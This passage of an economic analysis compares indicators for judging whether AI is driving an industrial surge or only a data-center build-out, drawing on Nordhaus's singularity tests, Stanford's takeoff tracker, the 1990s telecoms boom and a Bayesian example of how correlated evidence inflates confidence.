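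| Series | Publication lag | Noise | Typical false alarm | Power to separate the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid requests (Texas) | 2.5 weeks | Very high | Duplicate requests, filing deadlines | Low |
| Data-center construction (US) | 1 month | Revisions of up to 30% | A bubble | Low |
| Factory construction (US) | 1 month | Moderate; a few huge projects matter | Chip subsidies | Medium; high with a breakdown by industry |
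| Power-equipment orders | A few weeks after each quarter | High | Double or early ordering | Low |
| Chip and server trade | 1 day to 5 weeks | Low, but prices distort values | Dearer memory, stockpiling | Low |
| Commercial electricity sales (US) | 8 weeks | Weather | A hot summer | Medium; shows whether chips are running |
| Industrial electricity sales (US) | 8 weeks | Fairly low | New chip plants, a switch from gas or coal | High, but late |
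| Machine-tool orders (Japan) | 9 to 11 days | Moderate | Car investment, data-center parts | Medium |
| Robot output (China) | 15 to 19 days | Growth rates can shift by several points | Industrial policy | High if growth lasts |
| Satellite images | Days to months | Power estimates often off by up to 1.4 times | Finished but idle buildings | Medium; confirms that sites exist |
| GDP (US) | 30 days after each quarter | Average revision of 1.3 points | Swings in trade | Low |

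No single indicator can distinguish an industrial surge from an investment boom. The most convincing evidence of a surge would be fast growth in machine-tool orders, robot output and industrial electricity sales for a year or more, in several countries, while new factory construction shifted toward machinery and metals. The data for late 2026 do not show this combination. US factory construction is falling, industrial electricity use is barely growing, and German machinery orders are flat. Chinese robot output is growing quickly, but China also has a policy of promoting robots.

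### Nordhaus's six tests

Economists have also looked in economy-wide statistics for signs of an approaching acceleration in growth. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year and proposed six tests of whether information technology was about to cause one.

The tests come from a model in which output requires labour, which hardly grows, and information capital, which improves rapidly. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms can replace labour with capital. If it is above one, capital takes a growing share of income as it improves, and growth accelerates. If it is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth in output per person eventually stops. At any moment,

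growth in output = *s* × (growth in the amount of capital + improvement in its quality) + (1 − *s*) × growth in labour

where *s* is capital's share of income. Suppose labour is constant and capital improves by 10% a year. With a capital share of 40% and a capital stock growing 3% a year, output grows 5.2%. With a share of 80% and a capital stock growing 15%, it grows 20%. In Nordhaus's simulation, which sets the elasticity at 1.25, growth becomes enormous after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes.

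| Test | What Nordhaus found for the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Close to one, too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | About 1% a year in 2000–2014, far below the 1950s peak | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
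| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising slowly | Positive |
| Rapid productivity growth hidden by poor measurement | No broad acceleration outside information technology | Negative |

The last test works because other industries buy computers. If official statistics greatly understated how much computers had improved, those industries would seem to be producing more for no visible reason.

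Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line. Capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, and information capital's share would take more than a century to get there. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches 80%. Nordhaus called such projections primitive, and a straight line drawn through years without an acceleration cannot predict one.

Some of the tests are poorly suited to an industrial surge. In Binder's model, machinery and metals expand far more than data centers, so information capital's share might well fall during a surge. Running factories around the clock would also raise output from the same machines, which would lower the ratio of capital to output.

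### How the Stanford tracker works

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* turned Nordhaus's idea into a monthly scoreboard of 12 US indicators, the Takeoff Tracker. The tracker keeps his tests of productivity, capital's share and information capital's share. The lab dropped two of his other tests because they are hard to measure regularly, and a third, the capital-output ratio, because a takeoff could push it either way. The indicators it added include output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, primary energy consumption and electricity generation.

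The network-adjusted capital share is the added indicator closest to an industrial surge. It measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. Suppose a machine sells for $100, and its maker spends $40 on wages and $30 on parts and keeps $30 as income from capital. If half the price of the parts also goes to capital further up the chain, the machine's share is 45%. A share of 100% would mean a closed production loop with no paid labour at any stage.

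To judge each indicator, the lab asks whether recent readings are unusually high by past standards:

1. It converts shares to log odds, ln(share / (1 − share)), because a share cannot exceed 100%.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. The model has autocorrelated errors, meaning that an unusually high reading tends to follow another high one.
3. It uses the fitted model to simulate many alternative histories and refits the trend to each, which allows for uncertainty about the trend itself.
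4. It simulates values after 2019 around each refitted trend's 2010 level, as if the trend had gone flat in 2010.
5. It compares the indicator's latest one-year average with the simulated one-year averages. A reading from the 80th up to the 95th percentile is mild evidence of takeoff, and anything higher is strong evidence. A reading at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence.

In June 2026 the tracker showed two strong readings, three mild ones and seven neutral ones. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) gives the same tally for May. By 1 July the lab had renamed it the Transformation Tracker, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) gave these verdicts:

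| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output; total factor productivity; labour productivity; primary energy; network-adjusted capital share for electronics, and the highest such share in any industry |
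| Contradictory | None |

The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation in either version. Electricity generation grew slightly faster than its historical average, while growth in output and primary energy was not unusual.

Only the rating for real interest rates changed between June and July, from neutral to mild. Economists disagree about how these rates should move. The lab expects them to rise before explosive growth, because people who expect to be rich see less reason to save. Nordhaus expected them to fall toward zero as growth accelerated. In the model in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), expected long-run growth rises to about 7% a year, but the risk-free rate rises by only half a percentage point because the future is so uncertain. A small move in interest rates is therefore weak evidence.

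### Strong readings that continue old trends

Both strong readings come from shares that were already rising long before generative AI, and the lab describes each as continuing that trend. An old trend can receive a strong rating because the simulations are centred on 2010.

Suppose a share stood at 40% in 2010 and has risen 0.4 points a year since the 1990s, and the simulated values scatter around 40% with a standard deviation of three points. The cut-offs are about 42.5% for mild evidence and 44.9% for strong evidence. If the share keeps rising at the same pace, it reaches 46.4% in 2026 and counts as strong evidence, even though its growth hasn't accelerated. Had the lab centred the simulations on the extended trend, 46.4% would be exactly the average simulated value.

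The lab chose 2010 because it treats the persistence of a trend as evidence. That makes sense for testing whether capital has become more important. But Nordhaus found that the same slow rise in capital's share was compatible with no singularity before about 2100, so we can infer little from the strong reading about whether one is near.

The mild readings are not very surprising either. If nothing had changed, a fifth of the indicators, or about two of the 12, would still land at or above the 80th percentile by chance. Of the ten indicators without strong readings, four are mild. Four or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time if the indicators were independent, and more often if they tend to move together. The July outcome is only slightly unusual.

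### The case for a build-out, and for watching earlier indicators

In July 2026, Soto and colleagues similarly concluded from different data that the evidence fits "a buildout phase" rather than the start of widespread displacement of workers. In their view, signs of a shift would be lasting changes in employment among groups exposed to AI, productivity gains that accompany the investment, or a widening productivity gap between more and less exposed industries.

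That last sign could be misleading in an industrial surge. Soto and colleagues class information, finance and professional services as highly exposed, manufacturing as moderately exposed and construction as barely exposed. If AI began to direct manual work, productivity might rise fastest in factories and on building sites, which would narrow the gap.

Other Federal Reserve economists also see a build-out. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that investment has climbed sharply but that the effects on jobs and productivity look small so far. US productivity growth has picked up, but they think most of the improvement began before generative AI could have caused it. Imas disagrees in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* and sees signs of AI in a large upward revision to the aggregate data in early 2026. The agencies may revise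 those figures again, so the disagreement will probably take years to resolve.

The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* argues that productivity is a poor early indicator of AI's economic effects, since many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology that companies had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. It recommends watching AI research spending, investment, model performance and the revenue of AI companies instead. These are useful early signs, but research spending and investment also rise in a bubble, so revenue is better evidence because it depends on customers.

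Wachter and Wachter treat investment as evidence of future productivity. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. They calculate that the investment expected through 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. The model gives between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra cumulative GDP growth by 2030, depending on how many further advances follow. The calculation assumes that investors' expectations are sound, which someone worried about a bubble would doubt.

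### The telecoms boom of the late 1990s

Investors have misjudged demand for a new technology before. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) date the US telecoms boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. New technology and new regulation had made the market hard to forecast, and the forecasts were very inaccurate.

*Seeing Double* (O'Trakoun, 2025) compared that boom with AI investment. The inflation-adjusted growth rates below, calculated from O'Trakoun's figures, cover the first ten quarters of each period.

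| US investment | Telecoms, early 1995 to mid-1997 | AI, late 2022 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | +37% (communications equipment) | +23% (information equipment and software) |
| Buildings | +8% (communications facilities) | +192% (data centers) |

The equipment figures are not a fair comparison, because the AI category includes ordinary office computers and all kinds of software. The building figures show a clearer difference. Data-center construction took off early, while construction of communications facilities was flat for most of the 1990s and surged only in 1999, a year before the bust. That late surge was therefore not a sign of healthy demand.

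AI investment is also larger relative to the economy than telecoms investment was. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP, according to Wachter and Wachter. Capital spending by five large technology companies equaled 1.2% of GDP in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter put it at 2.4% in 2026. These company figures overstate US investment because the companies also build abroad. Epoch AI avoids most of this problem by adding up US data-center construction, above-trend US spending on computers and an estimate for networking equipment.

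The telecoms boom left obvious physical signs. Gerena describes so many companies digging up streets in Washington, D.C., that the mayor imposed a moratorium on trenching. But the network had far more capacity than its traffic needed. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* gives an estimate that 95% of the fibre was unused in 2001. That figure is rough and probably overstates the waste, since companies often lay spare fibre while a trench is open.

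Some of the apparent growth involved no digging, because companies swapped and leased capacity on each other's routes and several could report the same miles. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates these shared miles from the miles each company owned and finds that physical construction of long-distance networks was not excessive. A count of trenches would have been more accurate than the companies' own totals.

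Demand eventually caught up with the extra capacity, as O'Trakoun notes, but the investment did not lead to a lasting acceleration in growth. Nordhaus estimates that productivity grew about 1% a year in the years just after the boom. Fibre carries data but cannot make more fibre or dig trenches, so the expansion could not continue once investors stopped paying for it.

An observer in 1999 could have learned more about the telecom boom from internet traffic than from the amount of fiber-optic cable being laid. The closest equivalents to traffic today are the electricity that data centers draw and the amount customers pay for AI. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that AI spending by businesses that use the payments company Ramp rose 1.65% in October 2026. If that continued, spending would grow about 22% a year, far more slowly than data-center construction. Spending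 is also concentrated, with 1% of businesses providing 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reports a Stanford study's conclusion that AI "is not yet paying its way".

However, Carollo and colleagues find that AI companies have grown extremely fast and already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. One slow month at Ramp's customers does not outweigh these findings. While spending is still rising, the physical data cannot show whether the build-out is a bubble.

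### How related series inflate confidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence from several series. It uses odds, so a 2% probability is odds of 1 to 49:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence in an industrial surge divided by the probability of seeing it otherwise. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 2% chance that a surge has begun and a 98% chance that there is only a compute build-out. Orders for transformers, gas turbines and machine tools then all jump. Each has a 90% chance of jumping in a surge and a 30% chance in a build-out, so each jump has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the three ratios gives 27, which raises the probability of a surge from 2% to 36%.

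This calculation is wrong if the three series share a cause. Data centers need transformers and turbines, and their suppliers need machine tools. Say that in a build-out there is a one-in-four chance that data-center demand is exceptionally strong. In that case each series has a 90% chance of jumping, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. The overall chance for any one series is still 30%, but the chance that all three jump is

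0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ = 0.183

instead of 0.3³, or 0.027. In a surge the chance is 0.9³, or 0.729, so the correct combined ratio is 0.729 / 0.183, or about 4.

| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of a surge |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 2% |
| Three jumps, treated as independent | 27 | 36% |
| Three jumps, allowing for the shared cause | 4.0 | 8% |
| The same, plus a jump in robot output with a ratio of 10 | 40 | 45% |
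| The same three jumps, plus a fall in factory construction with a ratio of 1/3 | 1.3 | 3% |

More series of the same kind would hardly help, because strong data-center demand would explain the jumps in all of them. An observer who treated ten such series as independent would be 99.9% sure of a surge, but the correct likelihood ratio could never exceed 4. One series with a different cause, such as robot output, is stronger evidence than any number of additional series from data-center suppliers. That ratio of 10 should be lower if government policy could explain the rise in robots.

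### A surge that starts in software

Observers who wait for physical evidence run the opposite risk of noticing a surge too late. If AI automates thinking first, the decisive advance might happen in software months before machine tool orders rise.

GDP would probably not show that advance. Korinek and McKelvey explain that national accounts treat most AI output as an intermediate good, which other businesses use up in making their own products, so it is left out of the final total. Quality adjustment is also a problem, because statistical agencies regard a price fall of 20% to 30% a year as exceptional even in fast-moving technologies, and the quality-adjusted price of running AI models has been falling much faster.

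How much warning would be lost depends on how quickly factories could respond. Suppose AI becomes able to run factories in January and machine-tool orders start to accelerate six months later. If annual growth in orders rises from 20% to 100% and monthly noise is 10%, the detection formula gives nine months of readings, so the change would become clear about 15 months after the advance. Even if robot output doubled every year from its 2025 level during that time, the stock of robots would grow by less than a third. The delay therefore matters less than it might seem, as long as growth begins from today's small production base. It would matter far more if machines could multiply within weeks, as Davidson and Hadshar think nanotechnology might eventually allow.

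Observers can shorten the wait by using software progress to set their starting probability. Suppose the indicators that the White House recommends, such as model performance and revenue, justify raising the starting probability in the Bayesian example from 2% to 10%. The three related jumps would then give a 31% chance of a surge instead of 8%, and adding the jump in robot output would give 82% instead of 45%. But observers should count the software evidence only once. Rapid AI progress also encourages companies to build data centers, so the resulting construction is partly the same evidence.

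Monthly shipments per hour worked in each industry might reveal AI-directed labour in existing factories before any new ones open. Such a change in a few industries could easily fail to show up in economy-wide labour productivity, which Stanford's tracker rates as neutral.
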